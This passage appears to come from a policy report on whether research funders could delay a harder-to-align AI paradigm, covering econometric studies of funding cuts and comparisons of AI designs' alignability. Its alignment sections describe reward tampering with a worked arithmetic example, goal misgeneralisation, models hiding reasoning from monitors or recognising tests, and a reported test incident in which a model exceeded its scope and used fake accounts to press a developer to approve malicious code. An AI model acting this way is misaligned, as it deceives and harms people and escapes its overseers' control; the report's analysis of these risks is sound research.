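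Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, applied the method to research grants at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They looked for narrow federal programmes whose budgets fell by at least 40 per cent in one year and later recovered. Such cuts often result from budget politics, as when Congress reserves money for something unrelated and leaves an agency short. If the research had become less promising, its funding would probably not have recovered.

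They found 61 programmes with one such cut and compared them with 210 that never had one. About 1,300 researchers had depended mainly on the first group and 16,700 on the second.

The researchers in the first group then spent 28 per cent less federal money and published about 15 per cent fewer papers. Most programmes recovered in less than three years, but these researchers' own federal funding stayed low for longer. Their chance of starting a high-tech company fell by about 80 per cent, while their chance of inventing something patented roughly doubled. Both were rare, and in an average year only about one researcher in 430 did either. The extra patents tended to attract fewer citations, and private companies owned more of them. Babina and colleagues think this happened because researchers turned to companies, which want to own what they pay for.

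The fall in publications is less certain than the other results. The year-by-year estimates are noisy, and the data include only biomedical publications, so they would miss most of what a computer scientist writes.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the lost money other funders replaced. Federal grants supplied about 80 per cent of the average researcher's funding, so losing 28 per cent of them should have reduced the total by about 22 per cent. It fell by 14 per cent, which suggests that other funders replaced a little over a third of the loss. Private funding rose by 29 per cent in fields that had any, but from such a small base that the increase would account for less than half of the replacement. Combining averages this way is crude, and the true share could be quite different.

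The cuts that Babina and colleagues studied are easy to analyse partly because they differ from the cut a funder would make to end a paradigm, which would be deliberate and permanent. Researchers who expect the money to return have a reason to wait, so a permanent cut would probably drive more researchers away.

Another problem with deliberate cuts is that funders may make them where they expect companies to step in. According to Babina and colleagues, one reason the US government gave for reducing DARPA's spending on university computer science was that companies were paying for more university research. A study of cuts chosen this way will find that companies replaced much of the money and that the cuts did little damage, but the result will not apply to fields that companies ignore.

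Sometimes no single field resembles A closely enough to serve as a comparison. The synthetic control method then combines several, giving each a weight so that the mixture matches A's history before the cut. Take some invented numbers. A published 100, 102 and 104 papers in the three years before its cut, field C published 60, 70 and 80, and field D published 160, 150 and 140. Neither looks like A, but 60 per cent of C plus 40 per cent of D gives exactly 100, 102 and 104. If C then publishes 120 papers in a later year and D publishes 130, the mixture predicts

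0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 130 = 124

papers for A. If A published only 90, the estimated loss is 34.

This method assumes that a mixture of C and D that followed A before the cut would have kept following it without the cut, and that the cut did not affect C or D. With only three years of data and dozens of fields to choose from, some mixture will match A by chance. A good match over fifteen years is much more convincing, but neural network research in the 1960s was less than fifteen years old when its funding ran out.

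### Using accidents in the funding rules

An instrumental variable changes how much money a field gets for reasons unrelated to the field's promise. Economists use only the variation in funding that comes from this instrument. The method assumes that the instrument affects results only through the money.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses such an instrument, drawn from the NIH's funding rules. Panels of scientists rank the applications in their own field. Each NIH institute, which is usually responsible for a disease or a part of the body, merges the rankings from different panels and funds applications in that order until its money runs out. An application near the cutoff may win or lose funding because of where other panels' applications happen to fall in the merged list.

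In the economists' example, ten cancer applications for $2 million each lie within five places of the cutoff. Five are about how cells signal to one another and five are about the physiology of tumours. If luck decides which ones succeed, each area can expect to win half of its applications, or $5 million. Three tumour applications and two signalling applications win, so tumour physiology gets a windfall of $1 million and cell signalling ends up $1 million short.

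Using these windfalls, the economists estimated that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. They counted all company patents on similar topics, including those that did not draw on NIH-funded work. If public money had merely displaced private research, that total would not have risen.

Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. If AI research spreads the same way, taking money from approach A would also slow work that borrows from A, possibly including work on approach B.

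The estimate applies to small changes in a budget. It can't be scaled up to a field that loses all its funding, because closing the last laboratory also ends the training of students and leaves nobody to review new proposals.

Accidents of location can serve the same purpose. Myers describes a study of small companies with research awards from the US Department of Energy. Some American states add 25 to 100 per cent to such an award, so two similar companies may receive quite different sums because of where they are. The comparison is valid only if companies in the generous states are not more or less productive for some other reason.

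The deficit law of December 1985 is a possible instrument for AI funding cuts because it had nothing to do with AI. But DARPA's managers still decided where the cuts would fall, and they cut AI less than new computer designs. If they protected the work they believed in, the size of each cut again depends on the work's promise.

### Drugs that cite vulnerable grants

Another approach is to start from successful products and trace the grants behind them. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat asked which drugs had drawn on research that a smaller NIH would not have funded. The Trump administration had proposed cutting the agency's budget by nearly 40 per cent, so the economists used review scores to mark the lowest-priority 40 per cent of grants from 1980 to 2007 as "at risk". They then searched for links to these grants in the patents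 on 557 drugs that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023.

How many drugs depended on the at-risk grants varies enormously with the definition. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the counts:

| Link between the drug's patents and at-risk grants | Drugs out of 557 |
|---|---|
| A patent directly acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 |
| At least a quarter of the citations are to at-risk research | 65 |
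| A patent cites at least one at-risk publication | 286 |

The last figure, about 51 per cent, drew the most attention. But a single citation may be a courtesy or background, and MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports the economists' warning that a citation does not mean the drug "could never have been developed in its absence". The stricter count of 65 drugs, or about 12 per cent, is a better guide to heavy dependence. Both counts leave out cases where a grant led to one discovery, which then led to another that the patent cites.

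Neither count measures what a cut would have done. Another funder might have paid for the same experiment, or another laboratory might have made the discovery two years later. One of Myers's slides is headed "paper trails are very misleading".

The study is more useful as a warning about how well a funder can choose. The summary of the article in Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* reports no evidence that grants with these links to drugs were lower in quality than those without. Expert reviewers had ranked the at-risk grants near the bottom of the funded list, yet many later drugs drew on them.

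### The American cuts of 2025

*Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports that in early 2025 US agencies terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation, affecting about 3,800 projects. Because the government chose many of the targets for political reasons, the cuts may eventually give economists unusually good evidence about the effects of funding cuts. Studies so far cover what researchers write about and what they intend to do, but it is too early to study what science lost.

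In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied economists after news spread that agencies were checking grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". They collected 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists often release working papers long before a journal accepts them, so a change of subject shows up quickly. They compared American universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those that depend on it less.

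At the more dependent universities, the share of papers using a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to the others. About half of this decline came from papers whose main question concerned those subjects, so the change went beyond wording. The number of papers did not fall noticeably more at the dependent universities. But when the researchers classified each author by their own university instead of the whole team's, the estimate dropped to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

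Rohner and colleagues found nearly the same result when they left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, and they conclude that self-censorship probably explains more of the decline than cancelled grants do. But economists at less dependent universities read the same news and may have censored themselves too. If so, the true effect is larger than the difference between the groups. A second comparison, with British economists, gave similar results, so any underestimate may be small.

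A funder's public disapproval can influence researchers it does not pay, as the ALPAC report did by making machine translation an embarrassing subject. An estimate based only on people who lost grants would leave out these researchers.

Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine. The share who said they were likely to stay in academia was 22 percentage points lower than the share who remembered feeling that way six months earlier. The drop for staying in the United States was 21 points. These before-and-after comparisons rely on respondents' memories, which the bad news may have coloured. Some respondents will also stay despite what they said.

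Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* that new physics PhDs left the US in 2025 at the highest rate in 30 years, but that there is no way to quantify the overall change.

### From papers to years of delay

The following example uses invented numbers to show how to turn counts of papers into a delay. The United States cuts its funding for approach A, while other countries do not. The comparison field keeps its funding in every country.

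| Papers per year | At the cut | Five years later | Expected without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the United States | 100 | 60 | 150 |
| Comparison field in the United States | 100 | 150 | |
| A abroad | 50 | 120 | 75 |
| Comparison field abroad | 50 | 75 | |
| A worldwide | 150 | 180 | 225 |

The comparison field grew by half in the United States, so A should have grown there from 100 papers to 150. It fell to 60 instead, 90 fewer than expected. The comparison field also grew by half abroad, so A should have reached 75 papers there. It reached 120, 45 more than expected. Foreign researchers therefore offset half of the American loss, and researchers worldwide published 180 papers on A instead of 225, or 20 per cent fewer.

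Growth of 50 per cent over five years is about 8.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the world's output of papers on A would have risen from 150 to 180 after about 2.25 years. It took five years, so the delay is

5 × log(225/180) / log(1.5) ≈ 2.75 years.

This estimate treats the whole foreign gain as a response to the American cut. If other countries would have expanded A by the same amount anyway, the world would have published 150 + 120 = 270 papers without the cut, and the loss would be a third instead of a fifth.

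The delay also depends on whether progress follows the yearly pace of research or its accumulated results. If, for simplicity, output changes by equal steps each year, the world publishes 840 papers on A in the five years after the cut instead of 975. Without the cut, it would have reached 840 after 4.4 years, so A is about 0.6 years behind in accumulated results. In yearly pace, A is 3 years behind. If B was two years behind A and the cut did not slow it, B overtakes A only if progress follows the yearly pace.

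### Money that moves into the comparison field

The example assumes that the cut did not affect the comparison field. Suppose instead that some of A's money and researchers moved there, and that 20 of the comparison field's 150 American papers would not otherwise exist. Without the cut, the comparison field would have reached 130 papers, and A should have too. A's American shortfall then falls from 90 papers to 70. The worldwide loss falls from 20 to 12 per cent, and the delay falls to about 2.1 years.

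The rival approach is the worst field to use for comparison, because a funder who redirects money will send it there. If ARPA's support for symbolic AI drew students away from neural networks, comparing the two fields counts each of those students twice, as a loss to neural networks and a gain to symbolic AI.

Comparing fields will instead understate the harm if the cut damages the comparison field too. After the ALPAC report, American sponsors also lost interest in other research on language. An economist who compared machine translation with the rest of computational linguistics would see both decline and might conclude that the report had done little harm.

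### Why papers do not measure capability

Paradigms compete on capability, and the number of papers published is a poor measure of it. The 1986 article on back-propagation did more for neural networks than hundreds of other papers, but it counts as one. Companies often publish little about what they build. Researchers who are stuck may also write more papers than researchers who are making something work.

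Weighting papers by citations helps only a little, because people cite what is popular. Hardly anyone noticed Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis on back-propagation for a decade, so a citation count in 1980 would have given it almost no weight.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. In Babina and colleagues' work, the same cuts look harmful if you count papers or new companies but helpful if you count patents.

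Scores on a fixed test are closer to what a funder wants to know. An economist could use the word error rate in DARPA's annual tests for speech recognition, and the results of the ImageNet contest for image recognition. Most of AI had no such tests when the early cuts took place.

### A feasible study of one AI cut

The closest existing work, *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026), studies the decline in American military funding for university research, which fell by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s under political pressure. Young scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. The universities also trained fewer PhDs. In the most exposed technologies, defence patents that drew on science first increased and later declined, so a study covering only the first few years would have found a benefit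 and missed the lasting loss.

This retreat would be a poor test for AI, because ARPA's AI funding for the main laboratories seems to have held up fairly well. Britain after the Lighthill report of 1973 looks like a better one. The cut has a clear date, and the field had one main funder, the Science Research Council. The council commissioned the report largely because of quarrels at Edinburgh, so laboratories elsewhere may have lost money over a dispute they had no part in. Their cuts are less likely to reflect their own poor results, although Lighthill criticized the whole field.

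The treated laboratories would be the British university groups that held AI grants in 1972. The study should measure how much each group depended on the council, because a cut should hurt a group that got 90 per cent of its money from the council more than one that got 30 per cent. It should analyse Edinburgh separately, since the quarrels might have damaged that laboratory even without a cut.

The study could compare British AI with other British computing research, such as programming languages, which faced the same economy and universities. AI laboratories in continental Europe, Canada and Japan are another possible comparison. American laboratories are less suitable because DARPA was changing its own demands at the time. Industrial automation and brain modelling are unsuitable because Lighthill approved of both and displaced AI researchers may have moved into them, so the study should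 count them as possible destinations instead. If theses on neural models increased in the places that lost the most AI funding, that would be direct evidence that a cut had helped a rival paradigm.

In the archives, a researcher would first reconstruct each laboratory's budget from about 1965 to 1985, using the council's grant files and the universities' accounts. The grant files should also show which applications the council refused, and the accounts should show how much of the lost funding other sponsors replaced. Nobody seems to have published either.

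Doctoral dissertations would be the best measure of output. Universities keep records of them, including those on unfashionable subjects, and each represents several years of a trained person's work. Two readers could sort them by paradigm without knowing where or when each was written. Because a doctorate takes at least three years, the effect of a cut in 1973 should appear around 1976. A sharp fall in 1973 itself would suggest the field was already in trouble.

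Citations could show whether later researchers, in Britain or abroad, built on the laboratories' work. The text-matching method that Myers used for NIH applications could measure how far each person's research topic shifted.

The study would also follow individual researchers through staff lists, acknowledgements and published papers, recording whether they changed subject, joined a company, emigrated or gave up research. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) counts scientists as having left research when they publish nothing for three years in a row. The study could use the same definition, though five years might be safer for the 1970s, when people published less often.

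The main weakness is the small number of laboratories, perhaps a dozen at most. One remedy is to pretend that each comparison laboratory had its funding cut and calculate its "loss" in the same way. If there are 20 comparison laboratories and none shows a loss as large as a given British laboratory's, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. The statistical evidence for any single laboratory could not be much stronger than that.

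We could probably learn from such a study how many people left AI, where they went and how much of the lost money other funders replaced. Its estimate of the delay would be much less certain, because Britain was a small part of world AI research and the most useful ideas could come from abroad.

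## Whether funders can tell which approach is harder to align

Economists can estimate how far a funding cut would delay an approach, but nobody has measured how hard any approach is to align. To decide which one to delay, funders have to rely on arguments about how each approach works and on tests of the only one that companies have built at full scale.

### What makes a system hard to align

People may be unable to inspect a system's goals. When developers train a neural network by trial and error, they choose what to reward, and the network's weights store whatever tendencies earned the reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* describes several cases where this went wrong. In one, researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn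 the red brick upside down.

In that case the reward was wrong. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a game full of monsters, one system learned to collect apples and shields, which protected it. When the researchers moved it to a game without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

People may also be unable to follow a system's reasoning. A single unit in a neural network may store information about both dogs and cars, so looking at the units one by one explains little. Supervisors can then judge the system only by what it does, and they may not find a problem until it has done something harmful.

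Training that rewards long-run results makes a system harder to align, because a system with more time has more ways to earn its reward. Suppose a system earns 1 point a day for honest work. It could instead spend 30 days gaining control of the mechanism that awards the points, earning nothing, and then give itself 2 points a day. Over *T* days, honest work earns *T* points and tampering earns 2(*T* − 30), so tampering earns more only if *T* is greater than 60. The system therefore has a reason to tamper if it is trained on a year's results, but not if it is trained on a week's.

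*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that the best strategy for any reward-maximising system able to carry it out is to tamper with its reward and protect itself from being switched off. The paper also reports that a leading developer has already seen one model try and fail to tamper with its reward.

Finally, behaviour may change as systems grow. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. This is especially a problem for a funder who wants to act early, because a young approach has only small systems to examine.

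### How the main candidates compare

The table applies these four tests to six designs, mostly as their supporters describe them. Real systems often combine several of the designs.

| Design | Can people inspect its goals? | Can people read its reasoning? | Does training reward long-run results? | Expected effect of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that reasons in text | Its written instructions, but not its learned tendencies | Mostly | Increasingly | It may need to write down less of its reasoning |
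| Model that reasons in hidden states | Its written instructions, but not its learned tendencies | Little or none of it | Usually | Unknown |
| Agent trained mainly by reward | No | No | Yes | It gets better at exploiting flaws in the reward |
| Brain-like design | Only by analogy with people | No | Depends on the design | Unknown |
| Predictor that does not act | It should have none | It should explain its answers | No | It should become more accurate and safer |
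| System with proved safety properties | The safety rules, which are written as mathematics | The proof does not require it | Depends on the system inside | The proof has to cover more possible effects |

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make an unusually optimistic case for language models. Their "language agents" store goals, beliefs and plans as English sentences in files, and repeatedly call a language model to choose their next action. In a simulated town called Smallville, for example, each agent had a written backstory with a job and relationships, and planned its day from its stored memories. People can read and correct a goal written in English, and the agent does not have to infer it from rewards. The agent is also less likely to confuse a goal with the means of reaching it.

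The two philosophers start from another writer's estimates, which imply about a 10 per cent chance that people will disastrously lose control of human-level AI if anyone builds it. They think language agents reduce this chance roughly tenfold. The 10 per cent is the product of four probabilities, 0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95. Lowering the first three to 0.15, 0.45 and 0.15 would reduce it to about 1 per cent, so three debatable adjustments are enough to make one approach look ten times safer than another.

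The main objection is that the language model inside the agent is still a neural network, with tendencies that aren't written in any file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves give the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, and which also explained how to steal without getting caught.

*Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, concludes that language agents face a higher risk of goal misgeneralisation. It disagrees with the philosophers partly because it compares language agents with models that only answer questions, while the philosophers compare them with agents trained by reward. Both could be right, so a funder would have to know which of these alternatives would take over if language agents lost their funding.

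An approach that is easier to align may also be easier to misuse, because it will more reliably do what a criminal wants. A critic named Yum raised this objection to language agents. Kirk-Giannini shared many of Yum's concerns but replied that the original claim covered only the risk of losing control.

Recent language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with about 40 authors from rival AI companies, universities and safety organisations, explains why models must write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. For each word it writes, a transformer sends information through a fixed number of layers, and the later layers can pass their results back to the earlier ones only through the written text. A model with 100 layers that performs one step per layer must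 therefore write about 50 words to complete a calculation with 5,000 successive steps. People can usually understand these words because the models first learned from human writing.

Korbak and colleagues also describe the limits of reading a model's written reasoning. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, and a model might not write down the reasoning that would reveal its misbehaviour. Heavy training on results alone could also make the text less like ordinary English. They think reading the text can catch some misbehaviour but cannot by itself show that a model is safe.

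Other researchers have tried models that pass long lists of numbers back to themselves instead of words. The best argument for these hidden-state models is that they can do more reasoning without writing it out. But if a model reasons entirely in hidden states, we lose one of the few safety checks that work at all, which is reading its written reasoning, even though that was never a complete record. A mixed design might keep part of the reasoning visible.

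Funders have the clearest guidance on hidden reasoning, since researchers at competing companies agree that it would make oversight harder. That guidance concerns two kinds of neural network, though, so it doesn't help funders decide whether to prefer neural networks to something else. The remedies are also fairly narrow. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* suggests making it cheaper to train models with readable reasoning, so that developers lose less by keeping it.

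Sutton's case for agents trained mainly by reward is about capability. The best safety argument for such agents may come from Bengio and colleagues, who criticize them but also warn against learning by imitation. A model that imitates people can pick up deception and an instinct for self-preservation from them, and an agent that never learned from human writing would not copy these. A reward-trained agent might still develop both because they help it earn rewards, and its goals and reasoning would be much harder to read than a language agent's.

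### Two designs meant to be safe from the start

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. To keep the system's predictions from influencing events, users could ask it what would happen if it did not exist. An election forecast, for instance, would then leave out the effect of publishing it.

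The strongest argument for this design is that more computing power should bring the system closer to the correct probabilities, which are the single best solution to its training problem. An agent that maximises a flawed reward instead uses extra computing power to exploit the flaw.

The strongest objection is that a good predictor is most of what someone needs to build an agent. A short program could query Scientist AI for the action that is most likely to make a company richer, carry it out, and repeat. Companies would have good reasons to write such a program, because many jobs require action. Bengio and colleagues accept that people may build agents anyway, and suggest that Scientist AI could check each action an agent proposes and block the dangerous ones. This would make agents safer to use, and therefore more attractive to buyers.

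*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers prove that a system is safe. This requires a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the modelled effects against that statement. The result could be a proof that the system never has unacceptable effects, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

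They argue that testing alone can't provide this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and engineers brought the rate below 0.4 per cent a decade once they had a better theory.

But a bridge can fail in fairly few ways, while the mathematical model that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would have to include every future effect that matters to safety. If an AI system gives political advice, the model has to include politics. They also admit that "harm" is hard to define formally. The proof holds only as far as the model is accurate, so the approach looks most promising for narrow jobs such as controlling a power grid.

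Neither proposal is a clear rival to neural networks. Scientist AI would use deep learning, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a guarantee that covers a whole system, which could contain an ordinary neural network. A funder who stopped paying for deep learning to help these proposals would probably cut the research they depend on.

### Helping one approach can speed up another

A funder who knew which approach was easiest to align could still do harm by supporting it. Nick Bostrom described this problem with brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Emulation is attractive for alignment because the copy would have the motives of a particular person, and people have long experience of judging one another. Nielsen notes that in 2002 Bostrom mentioned the possibility that it might be important to reach superhuman intelligence this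 way.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that promoting emulation could backfire. The work would produce partial knowledge of how the brain operates long before anyone could copy a whole one. Engineers might use that knowledge to build brain-inspired AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any person. This AI could arrive before emulation, without an emulation's familiar motives and with a design its makers didn't fully understand.

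This can cancel the benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is 10 per cent if emulation comes first, 40 per cent if brain-inspired AI does and 30 per cent if some other kind of AI does.

| Which comes first | Chance without the funding | Chance with the funding | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Brain-inspired AI | 10% | 25% | 40% |
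| Other AI | 85% | 65% | 30% |

Without the funding, the overall risk is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 30 per cent. With it, the risk is 30.5 per cent, even though the funding doubles the chance of emulation, the safest result. On these figures, the funding increases the risk whenever it adds more than two percentage points to the chance of brain-inspired AI for each point it adds to the chance of emulation.

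Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the 1970s, when neuroscience and psychology kept neural network research going. A British funder who followed Lighthill's advice could have paid for brain modelling because it looked like a safe branch of biology, and so helped produce the paradigm that now leads AI.

Anders Sandberg, in a book chapter also titled *Differential technology development*, lists ways that technologies affect one another. One technology may be necessary for another, as clear glass was for telescopes, may change what another can do, as radio made telephones mobile, or may replace another, as petroleum products replaced whale oil. A funder who supports B to defeat A assumes that B will replace A. Among AI approaches, the other two relationships are at least as common. Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models, and would presumably use better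 predictors to improve agents.

### What safety writers expected before 2015

Suppose a funder in 2014 had asked the people most worried about advanced AI which approach to stop. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, compared ways to build a program that judges mortgage applications. They thought it might be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated neural network was discriminating by race, while programmers could far more easily inspect decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple questions.

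A funder following that advice would have cut funding for neural networks. The judgement behind it has held up fairly well, because researchers still can't reliably explain what goes on inside a large network. But the advice didn't account for the possibility that a supervisor might be able to read some of a network's reasoning, which matters a great deal for oversight. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalled that ten years earlier people had expected agents to be opaque networks that reasoned in long lists of numbers, with nothing for a supervisor to read. Korbak calls it luck that the field instead arrived at models that learn from human language and reason in it.

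For some years afterwards, safety researchers continued to focus on systems other than language models. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) observes that earlier work had mostly assumed an AI system that acts directly in the world, and took its examples from video games and simple grid worlds. One influential 2016 paper concentrated on such agents and said that speech and recommendation systems had relatively little potential to cause harm. Its first author, Dario Amodei, now heads Anthropic, whose main product is a language model. A funder who followed that paper would have left language research alone as harmless.

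Many of the older warnings about reward-trained agents apply again, because companies have since turned language models into agents and trained them heavily by reward. A funder who asked which approach was harder to align would have found sensible arguments for a different answer in 2014, when neural networks looked opaque, in 2023, when language agents looked reassuring, and after 2024, when reward-based training was growing quickly.

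### What tests of current models can establish

By 2026 a funder could look at evidence from very capable systems. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

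The incident is evidence that a readable goal is not enough. The testers knew what task they had given the model, but the problem was how the model pursued it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident to poor operational security and two alignment problems, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training or from the models detecting that they were being tested. If the specialists who ran the tests can't agree, a funder with less access has little chance of settling the question.

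Anthropic judged in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, up from "very low" in its previous rating (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this judgement in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

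Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their reason for agreeing still matters to a funder. If a system is safe because it is weak, its good record does not show that its approach is easy to align, and that record becomes less reassuring as the system improves. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

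Small tests also make comparisons between approaches weak. Suppose a rival system completed the same 43 runs without a violation. If its true violation rate were *p*, the chance of that would be (1 − *p*)⁴³, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 7 per cent. So 43 clean runs would establish, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate was below about 7 per cent. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is in doubt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their behaviour may change suddenly with scale.

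Funders also can't test language models against a comparable rival, because nobody has built a Scientist AI as capable as Mythos 5. Language models have a long public record of faults, while the alternatives have mostly promises. Reactor designs that nobody has run for decades can look better than light-water reactors for the same reason. A funder who compares the known faults of one approach with the intended virtues of another will nearly always prefer the second.

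### The timing dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Sandberg adds that the people affected are seldom aware of a technology when they could influence it most.

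For a funder, the dilemma is a trade-off between two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the funder has picked the approach that really is harder to align, and let *e* be the chance that the cut changes which approach wins. If a correct choice does as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the expected benefit is proportional to

*e* × (2*p* − 1).

At *p* = 0.5 the funder is guessing and the benefit is zero, however powerful the cut. Some invented values show how the benefit might change over an approach's life:

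| When the funder acts | *p* | *e* | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.036 |

In this example, the best time to act is the middle, when funders have some evidence and the approach is not yet locked in. A real approach may never have such a period. Neural networks won an image contest in 2012 and were attracting a large share of the world's technology investment little more than ten years later. Most of the evidence about aligning them arrived near the end of that time.

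Funders may be able to judge hidden-state reasoning before it becomes standard. Researchers already have good reasons to think it would be harder to oversee, and in 2025 the leading models still did their long reasoning in text. The argument for discouraging it is therefore stronger than the argument for cutting funding to neural networks as a whole, although neural networks would remain the leading paradigm.

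Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. A funder who tries to permanently change which paradigm wins wants the opposite, because the cut succeeds only once the new leader is too far ahead for anyone to reverse the choice.

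## How far a funder could shift the outcome in 2026

DARPA's 2026 budget is about $4.3 billion, and AI is only one of many things it pays for. On 18 November, Anthropic priced a share offering worth $81 billion, almost nineteen times as much (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). In the ten years from 1964, DARPA supplied perhaps three quarters of American funding for AI. No single funder has a share close to that today, so even one that picked the right paradigm to defund would struggle to hold it back.

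### Money for the leading approach and its rivals

The largest sums come from technology companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is about DARPA's yearly budget every two days. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

Not all of the four companies' spending goes to AI, and much less of it goes to AI research. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and data centres also run ordinary software and serve customers. DARPA's budget is 0.6 per cent of the four companies' spending, so its share of AI research is larger than that, but it must still be small.

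Approaches designed to be safer have far less money. Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals. It started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By August it had raised more than $35 million and won a grant from the Gates Foundation (Hemmadi, 2025). In September 2026 it announced up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) from the Canadian and German governments (LawZero, 2026), an amount the four technology companies spend in less than three hours.

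Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims at mathematical guarantees of safety. Its budget is £59 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The agency had planned to give £18 million of this to a non-profit team to develop the necessary machine learning, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part as cancelled.

The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The leading companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon supply most of the capabilities the team was meant to build. ARIA therefore chose to expand its tools for checking proofs, which any developer can use. One early goal is a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works.

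A public funder of an alternative approach stopped paying for a separate machine learning effort because the leading approach was doing so well. That was a sensible use of a small budget, but as the leading approach improves, a cautious funder gains less by duplicating its abilities, and the alternative comes to depend on it.

Private investors have put more into world models, which learn how an environment looks and changes. World Labs, co-founded by Fei-Fei Li, announced $230 million in funding in 2024. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, announced about $1 billion in March 2026. Their investors want a profit. World models are also neural networks, and nobody has shown that they would be easier to align.

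### What each kind of funder could do

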